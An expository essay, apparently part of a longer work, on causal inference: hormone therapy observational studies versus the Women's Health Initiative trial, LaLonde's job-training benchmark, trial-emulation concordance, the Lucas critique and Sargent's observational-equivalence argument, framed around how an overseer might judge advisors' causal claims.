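Doctors prescribe hormone therapy to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. By the 1990s many also hoped it would prevent heart disease, and American prescriptions had risen from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, which gives these figures, cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which women taking estrogen with progestin had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease than women not taking hormones. The meta-analysis pooled only observational studies, so the women and their doctors had chosen who took the drugs.

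Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, reported similar results from the Nurses' Health Study, which had sent nurses a questionnaire every two years since 1976. They followed 70,533 postmenopausal women with no previous heart disease for up to twenty years and counted 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths. After adjustment for age, current hormone users had 0.54 times the risk of women who had never used hormones. Users also tended to be leaner and to smoke less, and allowing for these and other known risk factors moved the figure to 0.61. Adding diet, exercise, aspirin and vitamins moved it only to 0.64. For women on estrogen with progestin the relative risk was also 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.85. (If chance is the only source of error, 95% of intervals calculated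 this way contain the true value.)

By the E-value formula, a hidden risk factor could account for a relative risk of 0.64 if it was 2.5 times as common among non-users and multiplied the risk of heart disease by 2.5. To account for the link between smoking and lung cancer, both figures would have to be about 17.5.

Researchers could randomly assign hormone therapy, unlike smoking. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reported a Women's Health Initiative trial in which 40 American centres gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either the combined therapy or a placebo. The trial was planned to last 8.5 years, but the investigators stopped it after an average of 5.2 because the harms exceeded the benefits. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease, which compares the rate of new cases on the therapy with the rate on placebo, was 1.29, with a confidence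 interval of 1.02 to 1.63. The trial therefore ruled out a large coronary benefit much more firmly than it established coronary harm.

The observational and randomised studies agreed on stroke. Grodstein and colleagues had found a relative risk of 1.45 among women on the combined therapy, and the trial's hazard ratio was 1.41. The same nurses, questionnaires and statistical methods had produced one claim that the trial supported and another that it contradicted.

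### Starting hormones and already taking them

One way to look for the source of such an error is to ask what trial the observational study was trying to imitate. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, recommend treating every causal analysis of a large database as an attempt to imitate a trial. In this approach, called target trial emulation, the analyst specifies who could enter the trial, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would begin, and then applies the same rules to the records.

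Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, had already divided the nurses' records into a sequence of "trials". At the start of each trial, they grouped the eligible women by whether they were starting the combined therapy. Each woman stayed in her group for the analysis even if she later started or stopped the therapy, which is how researchers usually analyse a randomised trial.

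| Study of estrogen with progestin | Coronary heart disease (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Nurses, current users against never-users | 0.64 (0.49–0.85) |
| Nurses, starters against non-starters, whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |
| Nurses, starters against non-starters, first two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) |
| Women's Health Initiative trial | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |

The apparent protection disappeared when the comparison began at the start of treatment. *Point*, an article on studies that enrol people already being treated, explains why. Hormones seem to raise the risk of a heart attack in the first years of use, and most current users had already survived those years when researchers began to follow them.

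An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 women start a drug and 1,000 similar women do not. In each group, 100 women have vulnerable arteries, and only they have heart attacks. Their risk is 10% a year without the drug, which raises it to 50% in the first year and has no effect afterwards. In the first year, 50 starters and 10 non-starters have heart attacks. That leaves 50 vulnerable women among 950 users and 90 among 990 non-users, so in the second year there are 5 heart attacks among users and 9 among non-users. The relative risk in a study that begins in the second year and admits only women without heart disease will be 0.58, although the drug has caused 36 heart attacks and prevented none.

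The nurses' study was open to this error because Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman by what she had reported at the start of a two-year period. If a woman began hormones a month after returning her questionnaire and had a heart attack later that year, she counted as a non-user. Grodstein and colleagues warned that they could say little about the first months of use, and their estimate for women in the first year of treatment rested on nine cases. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* uses the nurses' study as its example of "prevalent user bias" and recommends admitting only people who have not used the treatment for some set period.

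On a logarithmic scale, 0.96 is almost three-fifths of the way from 0.64 to the trial's 1.29. This is a rough measure, since the reanalysis also changed which women were eligible. Hernán and colleagues concluded that length of follow-up and time since menopause could largely explain the rest of the gap. Their hazard ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* reports a similar pattern in the trial itself, with relative risks of 0.89 for women less than ten years past menopause, 1.22 for those ten to nineteen years past it and 1.71 for those twenty or more years past it.

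Another randomised trial, in women who already had heart disease, supports the idea of early harm. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports a hazard ratio of 1.52 in the first year and 0.67 in the fourth and fifth. The later figure does not necessarily mean that hormones eventually protect the heart, because by then the two groups had lost different women, as in the invented example, and random assignment no longer guaranteed that the women remaining in each group were alike.

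Some of the researchers behind the reanalysis disagreed about what it showed. Hernán, who believes that counting existing users played a key role, recalls that one co-author withdrew after the journal had accepted the paper and that others published critical commentaries on it. *Comparing hormone therapy effects in two RCTs and two large observational studies* (Hartz, He and colleagues, 2013) gives a reason to think that confounding mattered too. It compared women taking a placebo in a trial with women in an observational study who took no hormones. After adjustment for measured risks, the placebo group's rate of heart attacks was still 1.37 times as high. This suggests that even detailed questionnaires miss important causes of heart disease. It does not measure the bias in the nurses' study, because trial volunteers may differ from other women in ways that hormone users and non-users within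 one study do not.

Advisors A and B in the drug example disagreed about a hidden cause but agreed on the action. In the hormone case, the action itself was unclear. Starting hormones is a different intervention from continuing them after several years without a heart attack. The two apply to different groups of women and have different effects. An overseer has to get an advisor to specify which one it means before comparing its claim with a trial. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later emulation using Swedish national registers, estimates the effect of starting. For three common oral treatments, it found hazard ratios for cardiovascular disease between 0.93 and 1.13, none clearly different from 1.

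### A job-training experiment with a known answer

*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes a similar comparison from 1986, in which Robert LaLonde used an experiment to test the statistical methods that economists relied on when they had no experiment. The National Supported Work programme offered up to a year of training, followed by help looking for work, to people with very poor job prospects, including women on welfare and men who had used drugs, committed crimes or dropped out of school. A lottery decided which applicants took part. LaLonde's data covered 297 trained men and 425 male controls, and 600 trained women and 585 female controls. In the experiment, training raised later annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

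LaLonde then replaced the randomised controls with people from two national surveys. He applied seven regression methods to each of six comparison groups. Many of the estimates were large and negative, which would mean that training had reduced people's earnings, and they varied widely between methods. Models that also predicted who would join the programme came somewhat closer to the experimental result, but their estimates were imprecise and still varied a good deal. LaLonde also checked how well the models fitted the data, but these checks did little to identify the ones that agreed with the experiment. Someone overseeing an advisor by checking its predictions would have had the same difficulty.

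Part of the trouble was that the survey groups were so unlike the trainees. The men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, and those in the two surveys about $14,000 and $19,000. In 1989 James Heckman and Joseph Hotz proposed using statistical tests to discard the worst methods. As Imbens and Xu point out, this still left many methods that fitted the data reasonably well but relied on different assumptions. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got close to the experimental answer by using trainees whose earnings were known for two years before the training and comparing them only with similar men from the surveys.

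Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise on Dehejia and Wahba's sample with ten methods, many of them recent. They also trimmed the data to keep only trainees and survey members with similar recorded characteristics.

| Comparison group | Experimental answer | Unadjusted difference | Estimates after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, all data | $1,794 | −$8,497 | all positive, several close to the answer |
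| First survey, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | centred on the answer |
| Second survey, all data | $1,794 | −$15,204 | $4 to $2,420 |
| Second survey, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | all negative |

With the first survey, the modern methods look reliable. Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, using the same methods to estimate the "effect" of the training on earnings in 1975, before it had taken place. The correct answer is zero. Every method gave a large negative estimate with either survey, so the trainees had been earning less than apparently similar men for some reason other than the training. The test is not conclusive, because it has to leave out 1975 earnings and employment, which the main analysis can adjust for. But its results don't support the assumption that the main analysis needs, and researchers normally have no experimental result to check their estimates against.

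Methods that got the average effect right also failed on smaller groups. In the experiment, estimated effects for men with different characteristics ranged from −$236 to $3,817. The untrimmed data from the first survey gave a range of −$5,667 to $7,102, and training appeared to have lowered earnings for more than a quarter of the trainees. With LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the modern estimates of the average effect were negative. Imbens and Xu therefore regard the well-known success with the first survey as an outlier. They describe one dataset that passes the placebo test, a survey of Massachusetts lottery players with six years of earnings from before they won. A longer earnings history probably captures more of what makes people's later earnings differ.

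### Thirty-two drug trials copied with insurance claims

LaLonde had one programme to test against, whereas the RCT-DUPLICATE project imitated 32 randomised drug trials using three American databases of insurance claims. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, the researchers chose trials that mattered to drug regulators and whose treatments, outcomes and entry rules could be identified in claims data. The trials included large and small effects, and compared drugs with either placebos or rival drugs.

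Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, report a correlation of 0.82 between the project's estimates and the trials' results. It rose to 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could copy most closely. They made that division after the fact, which calls for some caution, but the other trials were hard to copy for understandable reasons. Insurance claims do not show drugs given in hospital, for example. Some trials required patients to stop their existing medicines on entry, which doctors rarely do in ordinary practice, and some drugs took longer to work than patients usually kept taking them.

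Wang and colleagues then reviewed 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE. The studies contained 106 pairs of a trial and its emulation, nearly all concerning drugs. Wang and colleagues judged the emulation to be a close copy of the trial in 62 pairs.

| Measure of agreement | All 106 pairs | 62 close copies |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Emulation's estimate lies within the trial's 95% interval | 69% | 79% |
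| Difference is within the range expected from chance | 79% | 87% |
| Same direction and same verdict on statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

Even two perfect trials of the same drug would not always agree. If they had the same precision and estimated the same effect, one trial's estimate would fall within the other's 95% confidence interval about 83% of the time, and the difference between their estimates would not be statistically significant 95% of the time. Emulations that closely copied their trials come fairly near both figures. The correlation is a weaker test than it looks, because it would be perfect even if every emulation overstated the hazard ratio by the same factor.

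An average can also look accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Across all the pairs, the emulation's ratio was on average 0.97 times the trial's, almost exact agreement. But it was 0.76 times the trial's for blood clots in the veins and 1.20 times for respiratory outcomes. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found a similar pattern in 29 earlier reviews of observational drug studies in general. The median ratio to the trial result was 0.92, yet 43.2% of the comparisons differed by an amount that the paper classes as extreme.

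### Trusting an advisor on claims that no trial has tested

An overseer could grade advisors by asking them about actions whose effects trials have already measured and comparing their answers with the trial results. It could then rely on the best performers where no trial exists. These grades would provide information that forecasting records lack. In LaLonde's study, for example, some methods passed their tests of fit but failed to match the experimental results.

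An overseer could easily generalise from tested to untested claims if it could draw the test questions at random from all the questions it cared about. If an advisor answered 32 such questions correctly and made no mistakes, the overseer could be 95% confident that the advisor would be wrong on fewer than about 9% of the rest. But trials are not a random sample of questions. Researchers run them where an experiment is affordable and ethical, and RCT-DUPLICATE chose only those that insurance data could imitate. Wang and colleagues give some idea of how much this leaves out. Of the 541 papers they rejected after reading them in full, 446 had emulated a hypothetical trial, so there was no trial result to check them against.

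A good average record would leave an untested claim uncertain, even if the claim resembled the tested ones. In 83% of Wang and colleagues' pairs, the emulation's hazard ratio was between 0.70 and 1.43 times the trial's. If a new emulation gave a hazard ratio of 0.80 for an untested drug, an error within that range would mean that a trial's result could be anywhere from 0.56, a large benefit, to 1.14, a harm. Some of this spread comes from chance variation in the trials. The design features that Wang and colleagues examined explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement, so checking those features would probably do little to reduce an overseer's remaining uncertainty.

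The outcome and the population can matter as much as the advisor's skill. An overseer who had graded the nurses' study on stroke would have had good reason to trust it, and would then have received bad advice about heart disease. In Wang and colleagues' review, two emulations of a trial in which 66% of patients were men used records in which 98.8% were, and neither agreed with the trial. The true effect can also change with the population: the job-training experiment found an effect of $886 for LaLonde's men and $1,794 for the subset that Dehejia and Wahba used.

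Some researchers emulate a trial with observational data, check that the results agree, and then apply the same protocol to groups the trial left out, such as pregnant women or patients with several diseases. This is probably the most defensible use of observational data, because the drug, the data and the method all stay the same. It still assumes that doctors choose treatments for the new group in much the same way, or at least for reasons recorded in the data. Even when the average effects agree, estimates for particular groups can be far off, as Imbens and Xu found for some kinds of men.

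An advisor may also have known the answers. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* notes that RCT-DUPLICATE selected some trials that were still running, but according to Wang and colleagues, every emulation in their review came after the trial's publication. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol. Analysts who know the right answer can adjust their choices until they reach it, perhaps without meaning to, and may not publish their failures. A language model may have read the trial report. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which 16 observational studies, published before the corresponding trials, overstated the mortality benefit by a factor of 1.31 on average. Those studies did not emulate trials, so their weaker designs may explain part of the error. An overseer can remove the doubt by making advisors commit to their answers before a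 trial's results are released.

Reusing the same test causes a similar problem. LaLonde's data became a standard benchmark, and if researchers try many methods on it and keep the ones that come close to $1,794, some will have succeeded by luck. New trials would test the methods they kept more fairly.

An advisor's record of predicting trial results is most useful when the next claim concerns a similar treatment, outcome and population, when people receive the treatment for similar reasons, and when the advisor made its earlier predictions without knowing the results. It is less useful for actions on a much larger scale. The job-training experiment compared a few thousand people in a labour market that stayed much the same. If a government trained millions, they would compete with one another for jobs and employers might change whom they hired, so an advisor that had predicted the experiment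 perfectly could still be wrong about the policy.

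## The Phillips curve: two theories that fit the same history

People respond to what they expect a government to do as well as to what it has done. Economists learned how much this matters for policy advice through a long dispute about inflation and unemployment. In 1958, A. W. Phillips found that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. The curve he fitted to data from 1861–1913 also predicted the 1948–1957 figures well.

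Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States, with price inflation in place of wage growth. They marked two points on it, which Schwarzer describes in *Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve and the “Menu of Choice”*. Stable prices would require unemployment of 5 to 6%, and lowering unemployment to 3% would mean accepting inflation of up to 5%. Their caption called the curve a "menu of choice".

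Samuelson and Solow warned that the menu was good for only a few years and that policy itself might shift it. Abba Lerner, who commented on their paper, added that as people adjusted to inflation, it would have to keep rising to have the same effect on output. Historians disagree about how readers understood the paper. Thomas Sargent recounts that Christina and David Romer give the 1960 paper an important role in the policy mistakes behind America's largest peacetime inflation. In *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, Forder found that economists who wrote about the paper during the 1960s did not take it to advocate inflation. Solow later conceded that, despite the warnings, readers were left with the impression that the menu was real.

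Reading the curve as a menu turns a recorded association into a claim about the effects of an action. That action has to be defined carefully, because governments don't set unemployment or inflation directly. Solow said in 1966 that he had never believed inflation created jobs. He thought strong demand produced both inflation and employment, so a government that stimulated demand would get both.

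In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps explained the curve differently. In Friedman's version, a general rise in prices and wages leads people to work and produce more only while they mistake it for a rise in their own real pay. Once they expect the inflation, unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate. By this account, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would disappear if a government tried to exploit it.

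In 1975 American unemployment averaged 8.5% while consumer prices rose by about 9%, a combination far off Samuelson and Solow's curve. This was evidence against a stable tradeoff between inflation and unemployment, but not a clean test of Friedman's explanation, because the price of oil had recently quadrupled.

### Why a fitted line can fail when policy changes

In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, generalised the objection to treating the Phillips curve as a menu of policy choices. His argument is now known as the Lucas critique. Governments compared policies using large models whose relations were fitted to past behaviour, such as how much households spend out of their income. But people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so a change of policy will change those relations. Lucas argued that a model's success at forecasting was no evidence that its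 relations would hold under a new policy, and therefore no evidence that it could be used to compare policies.

A small model shows the problem. Let *y* be output, measured in per cent above or below its trend, and suppose that only unexpected inflation affects it:

y = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Inflation has varied at random around an average of 2%, so people expect 2% every year. The equation then becomes

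y = −1 + 0.5 × inflation,

and an economist who has never thought about expectations will find exactly this line in the records. Now the government considers raising average inflation to 5%. According to the line, output will rise from its trend to 1.5% above it, and stay there.

| Inflation | What people expect | Output according to the line | Output in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
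| 5% | 2% | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 5% | 5% | +1.5 | 0 |
| 2% | 5% | 0 | −1.5 |

The line correctly predicts unemployment in a year when inflation unexpectedly reaches 5%, as the records of such years confirm. Its prediction fails under a lasting policy of 5% inflation, because people come to expect 5% and the gain in employment disappears. If the government then brings inflation back to 2% before expectations adjust, it causes a recession that the line does not predict.

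This model has no hidden common cause, unlike those of Advisors B and C. The line fails because expected inflation never changed while the economist collected data, so the records don't show what happens when it changes.

How people form expectations is therefore crucial. If they always expected last year's inflation to continue, a government could raise inflation by one point every year and keep output half a point above trend for good. Lucas assumed rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts match how inflation actually behaves. Such people would notice the yearly increase and start to expect it. In *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, Sargent stresses that the natural-rate theory has severe consequences for policy only when combined with rational expectations or some equally strict assumption.

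Policy can also change the slope of the line. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level, so when their price rises they have to guess how much of the rise is just inflation. They produce more only in response to the part they believe is a gain relative to other prices. If each 1% of perceived gain raises output by 1%, the slope is

τ² / (τ² + σ²),

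where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. When the two are equal, the slope is 0.5, as in the example. If policy makes σ² three times as large, the slope falls to 0.25. A government that often surprises people in order to raise output will therefore get less output from each surprise.

Lucas applied the same reasoning to a tax credit for business investment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by treating each tax change as permanent. But governments often use a credit to fight a recession, and firms that expect it to end soon have a reason to buy sooner. "Introducing the credit" can therefore mean more than one intervention, as "taking hormones" can, depending on how long firms expect the credit to last. Lucas considered a credit that is usually unavailable for five years at a time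 and then lasts for one. Using Hall and Jorgenson's figures for the cost of capital and depreciation, he calculated that introducing it would raise the amount of capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. He thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

A fitted model can still forecast well. Lucas noted that professional forecasters improved their forecasts by adjusting their equations after a run of errors. In the example, a forecaster whose line overstated output by 1.5 points for a few years would lower its intercept from −1 to −2.5, making the forecasts accurate again. But if the government then asked about raising inflation from 5% to 8%, the corrected line would again predict a lasting gain of 1.5 points. An overseer who looked only at recent forecasting errors would see one bad spell in an otherwise good record.

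Economists had the idea before Lucas. In 1938 Ragnar Frisch discussed which economic relations would survive a change in the others, and in 1944 Trygve Haavelmo developed the point with the example of a car. Someone could measure precisely how a car's speed on a flat, dry road depends on the throttle. The measurements would help in driving on that road, but they wouldn't show how the car would behave on a hill or with a different engine. Lucas credited Frank Knight, John Muth and Friedman, and wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms.

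### Sargent's two theories

Lucas's economist made an avoidable mistake by ignoring expectations. *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (Sargent, 1976) describes a harder case, in which economists know both theories but still can't tell from the historical data which is right.

A policy rule is the regular way in which a decision-maker sets an instrument in response to circumstances, and a regime is a period or setting in which one rule is in force. Suppose that under the present rule, inflation in each quarter is

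πₜ = 0.8πₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where πₜ is the gap between inflation and its long-run average and εₜ is an unpredictable disturbance. People know the rule, so they expect 0.8πₜ₋₁.

According to the surprise theory, only unexpected inflation affects output. Then

yₜ = 0.5(πₜ − 0.8πₜ₋₁) = 0.5πₜ − 0.4πₜ₋₁.

According to the level theory, inflation itself affects output, whether or not people expected it. Rising prices might lead customers to buy early, for example, which raises sales now and lowers them in the next quarter. If a point of inflation adds 0.5 to output now and takes away 0.4 in the next quarter, then

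yₜ = 0.5πₜ − 0.4πₜ₋₁.

Other influences add the same random disturbance to both equations. The theories are therefore observationally equivalent under this rule, like the three advisors' models of the drug.

The two theories lead to opposite policy advice. Under the level theory, a government can hold output 1% above trend by raising inflation to 2 points above its original rate in the first quarter, 3.6 points above it in the second, and so on towards a permanent increase of 10 points. This may be a poor trade, but the extra output lasts. Under the surprise theory, the gain lasts only until people understand the new policy. Output then returns to trend, while inflation remains 10 points higher.

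Sargent's result extends beyond this example to almost any two series, such as output and the money supply, from an economy whose statistical behaviour is stable under one regime. One can write an equation in which past values of money affect output, and another in which only past surprises about money do. Both equations also include past output, and both leave exactly the same errors.

The equivalence depends on letting surprises affect output in later quarters. If the coefficient on last quarter's inflation were −0.2 instead of −0.4, the data would rule out a surprise theory in which only the current surprise matters. But they would perfectly fit a theory in which each surprise adds 0.5 to output at once, 0.2 in the next quarter, 0.16 in the one after and so on. The policy implication would be the same, because a policy that everyone foresees still creates no surprises.

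Before this work, Solow and James Tobin had proposed a test that seemed to decide between the two theories using data from one regime. They treated expected inflation as a weighted sum of past inflation and required the weights to add up to 1, because if inflation rose once and stayed at its new level, people would eventually expect all of it. In the example, the surprise theory and the level theory fit equally well. With a weight of 1 on last quarter's inflation, the estimated effect of expected inflation is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the test rejects the surprise theory, which implies an effect of zero. With the correct weight of 0.8, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.4/0.8 = 0. The test rejects the surprise theory only because it assumes the weights add up to 1, which is wrong for an economy in which bursts of inflation fade.

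Sargent reports that Robert Gordon at first rejected the natural-rate theory using Solow's test, but his estimates got closer and closer to zero as he added more recent data. Other tests derived the weights from the actual behaviour of inflation. With post-war American data, these tests did not reject the theory for price inflation, but gave ambiguous results for wages and the money supply.

### Why held-out data from one regime do not help

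Forecasters often estimate a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest, to catch models that only matched accidents in the first part. Many people would regard success on the held-out data as the strongest evidence for a model.

Testing on held-out data can't separate the surprise theory from the level theory if all the data come from one policy regime. If an economist estimates both theories on thirty years of data and tests them on the next twenty, with the 0.8 rule in force throughout, the two theories' forecast errors will be the same in every held-out quarter. Phillips's curve, estimated on data from 1861–1913, passed a demanding test of this kind when it fitted the figures for 1948–1957. But neither period included a lasting attempt to keep unemployment low by accepting high inflation, so the curve's success supported forecasts under similar policies but was no evidence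 that such an attempt would work.

McCallum (1979), in *On the Observational Inequivalence of Classical and Keynesian Models*, and Charles Nelson responded to Sargent's argument. Sargent replied to both in *Causality, Exogeneity, and Natural Rate Models* (1979). With extra assumptions, the records can be used to distinguish the two theories without any change of regime. For example, suppose everyone knows that the central bank adds one point to inflation in the quarter before an election. Under the surprise theory, this extra point has no effect on output that quarter, because people expect it. Under the level theory, it raises output by half a point.

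Elections can distinguish the two theories only if they affect output in no other way. If a supporter of the level theory claims that uncertainty before an election also lowers output by half a point, the two theories fit equally well again. The election is an instrument, like cigarette prices in the smoking example, and using it requires the same assumption.

### Changes of policy as tests

A change in the rule can distinguish the theories without that assumption. Suppose the central bank starts returning inflation to its average faster, so that only 0.2 of any deviation carries over into the next quarter. People learn the new rule and expect 0.2πₜ₋₁. The surprise theory's equation becomes yₜ = 0.5πₜ − 0.1πₜ₋₁, while the level theory's stays the same.

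| Coefficient on last quarter's inflation | Old rule (0.8) | New rule (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise theory | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Level theory | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If inflation was 5 points above its average last quarter and is 1 point above it now, as everyone expected under the new rule, the surprise theory predicts that output is at its trend, while the level theory predicts that it is 1.5% below trend.

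The test may still take a long time. Suppose inflation surprises and the other disturbances to output both have a standard deviation of one point. If either theory is right, each quarter under the new rule provides on average 0.047 nats (the unit used for the drug trial) of evidence for it. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 64 quarters, or sixteen years. If the rule changed only from 0.8 to 0.6, it would take almost a century. These figures are optimistic because they assume that people learn the rule at once and that economists know both equations exactly.

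A change of regime is also not a randomised experiment, because governments tend to change their rules in a crisis, when much else is changing too. If the coefficient moved from −0.4 to −0.1, a believer in the level theory could say that the crisis had altered how customers behave. If it stayed at −0.4, a believer in the surprise theory could say that people had not yet understood the new rule.

Neftci and Sargent (1978), in *A little bit of evidence on the natural rate hypothesis*, tried the test on American data, using the money supply in place of inflation. They looked for a date when the rule for money changed, then checked whether each theory's equation for output was the same before and after. The figures below are p-values, each the probability of seeing at least as large a change in the estimates by chance if the true equation had stayed the same.

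| Data | Change in the rule | Level theory's equation | Surprise theory's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, post-war | 1965 | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| Monthly, 1919–1940 | after 1929 | 0.008 | 0.076 |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, the tests rejected stability for the level theory but not for the surprise theory. This favours the surprise theory only modestly, because its p-values are not far above the threshold. The second change also coincided with the start of the Great Depression. Sargent called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular". Lucas had made a similar comparison between countries with different policies and could not reject the natural-rate theory, but Sargent thought many rival theories would probably fit those data too.

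### How much the critique matters in practice

Later economists looked for the critique's effects in the models that central banks use. Many of these models are backward-looking, which means they forecast inflation and output from past values without representing expectations. If Lucas was right, their equations should shift when policy does. Economists can check this with a test of super-exogeneity, in which they first establish that the policy rule changed and then test whether the equation for the outcome changed with it. If the equation stayed the same, it might be usable for judging new policies.

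Studies found that the US Federal Reserve's responses to inflation and output had changed over recent decades, yet backward-looking models often appeared stable, which was puzzling. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) developed tests of whether small models survive changes in monetary policy, and their later work was among the research that found little sign of the instability the Lucas critique predicts.

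In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) offered an explanation. He built an artificial economy in which people have rational expectations, so the Lucas critique is true by construction. He changed the central bank's rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve's had changed and fitted a popular backward-looking model to the resulting data. The model usually looked stable because its coefficients moved too little for the change to show.

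His formula for a simple version of such an economy shows why. Suppose the central bank raises interest rates by 1.1 points for each point of inflation and 0.5 for each point of output above trend, then increases these responses to 2.5 and 1.0. In a backward-looking equation for output, this change lowers the coefficient on the previous period's output from 0.92 to 0.88 if people are only moderately forward-looking, and from 0.65 to 0.37 if they are extremely forward-looking. Rudebusch thought the moderate case was closer to the evidence.

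Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, had also used an artificial economy and reached a different conclusion. The critique had large effects in that economy, but the super-exogeneity test could not detect them in samples of realistic size. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's type of economy reproduces real fluctuations poorly, that its policy rules governed the money supply instead of interest rates, and that the fitted equations were too simple to be of current interest.

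Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found another weakness in the tests. They simulated the change in American policy around 1980, when the Federal Reserve began to respond much more strongly to inflation. In their simulation, the new rule makes the economy less volatile, so a backward-looking model's errors are smaller after the change. Common stability tests assume the errors are equally large before and after. When they are not, the tests often miss real changes in the coefficients. Once Lubik and Surico allowed for the difference in error size, they found the coefficients had changed in both the simulations and American data.

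Rudebusch and Lindé disagreed about how large the effects are, but they agreed that a backward-looking model can pass a stability test in an economy where the critique holds, which matters more to an overseer. If Rudebusch is right, such a model is good enough for comparing policies that differ about as much as past ones did. Neither result supports using it to evaluate a much larger change. The founding of the Federal Reserve in 1914 was a larger change, and the relation between three-month and six-month interest rates shifted at about the same time.

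### How good policy can hide the curve

Even when an economic relation is invariant, a central bank that uses it well can make it disappear from the data. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued this about the Phillips curve in a 2020 paper. By then many economists had noticed that inflation seemed to have little to do with output or unemployment, and some wondered whether the curve still existed.

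Suppose it does, and that people trust the central bank to keep inflation near 2%. Written with inflation on the left, the curve is

inflation = 2 + 0.5y + u,

where *u* is a cost shock, such as a rise in the price of oil. The central bank can steer output by changing interest rates. It wants inflation near 2% and output near its trend, so it minimises

(inflation − 2)² + 0.25y².

A surge in demand would push inflation and output above their targets together, so the bank cancels it completely. But a cost shock forces the bank to choose between higher inflation and lower output. The best compromise is y = −u, which makes inflation 2 + 0.5u. When oil adds two points to inflation, for example, the bank lets output fall 2% below trend and inflation rise to 3%.

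An economist who plots the resulting data will find that

inflation = 2 − 0.5y.

The slope in the data has the right size but the wrong sign. The bank has removed the movements in demand that would have revealed the Phillips curve, so the data show the bank's compromises between inflation and output instead. If the bank cared only about inflation, it would hold inflation at exactly 2% whatever happened to output, and the data would show no relation between the two. Inflation would still rise by a full point if the bank let output rise 2% above trend, but a politician might conclude from the data that the government could stimulate demand without causing inflation.

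A policy instrument can work without improving forecasts in the same way. *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* gives examples in which an effective instrument doesn't Granger-cause the outcome, meaning that the instrument's past values don't improve forecasts of the outcome beyond what the outcome's own past provides. Similarly, if a thermostat holds a room at exactly 20 degrees, past fuel use doesn't help predict the temperature, though turning off the heating would soon make the room cold. Economists already knew that a variable can also help predict an outcome without being any use for controlling it. An overseer therefore can't identify effective policies by asking which variables improve a forecast.

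To find the hidden curve, economists need movements in demand that the central bank did not cancel. McLeay and Tenreyro looked at American cities, because the Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country and so does not offset a boom in a single city. They found a steeper curve in the city data than in the national data. This comparison assumes that local cost shocks do not cause the local booms. Central banks also move demand when they set interest rates in ways that nobody expected. Under certain assumptions, economists can use these past surprises to work out the effects of a rule that no central bank has tried.

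## Monetary policy: what past surprises reveal about a new rule

A policy shock is a change in the policy instrument that the central bank's usual rule does not account for. If the Federal Reserve would normally respond to the state of the economy with an interest rate of 4% but sets 4.25%, the extra quarter point is a policy shock. If such shocks are unrelated to everything else affecting the economy, what follows them on average is their effect. They therefore resemble the coin flip in the drug trial, although nobody randomized them deliberately.

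McKay and Wolf (2023) proved in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that, in many standard models, past surprises are enough to judge a new monetary policy rule, provided that economists have measured the effects of enough different kinds of surprise. This holds even though people who know about a new rule will expect different interest rates in future, which is the problem behind Lucas's critique.

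### Finding the surprises

The first difficulty is finding the shocks. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reviews the attempts and what each assumes. The simplest approach fits an equation that predicts the interest rate from the information the central bank had, and treats its errors as shocks. This works only if the equation includes everything the bank responded to and none of those variables reacts to the shock within the same period. In 1998, Rudebusch found that shocks estimated this way had little correlation with surprises in futures markets, where traders bet on the Federal Reserve's rate.

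Christina and David Romer instead took the Federal Reserve's intended rate changes and removed the part that its internal forecasts could explain. Their method assumes that those forecasts contain everything the Federal Reserve knew about where the economy was heading.

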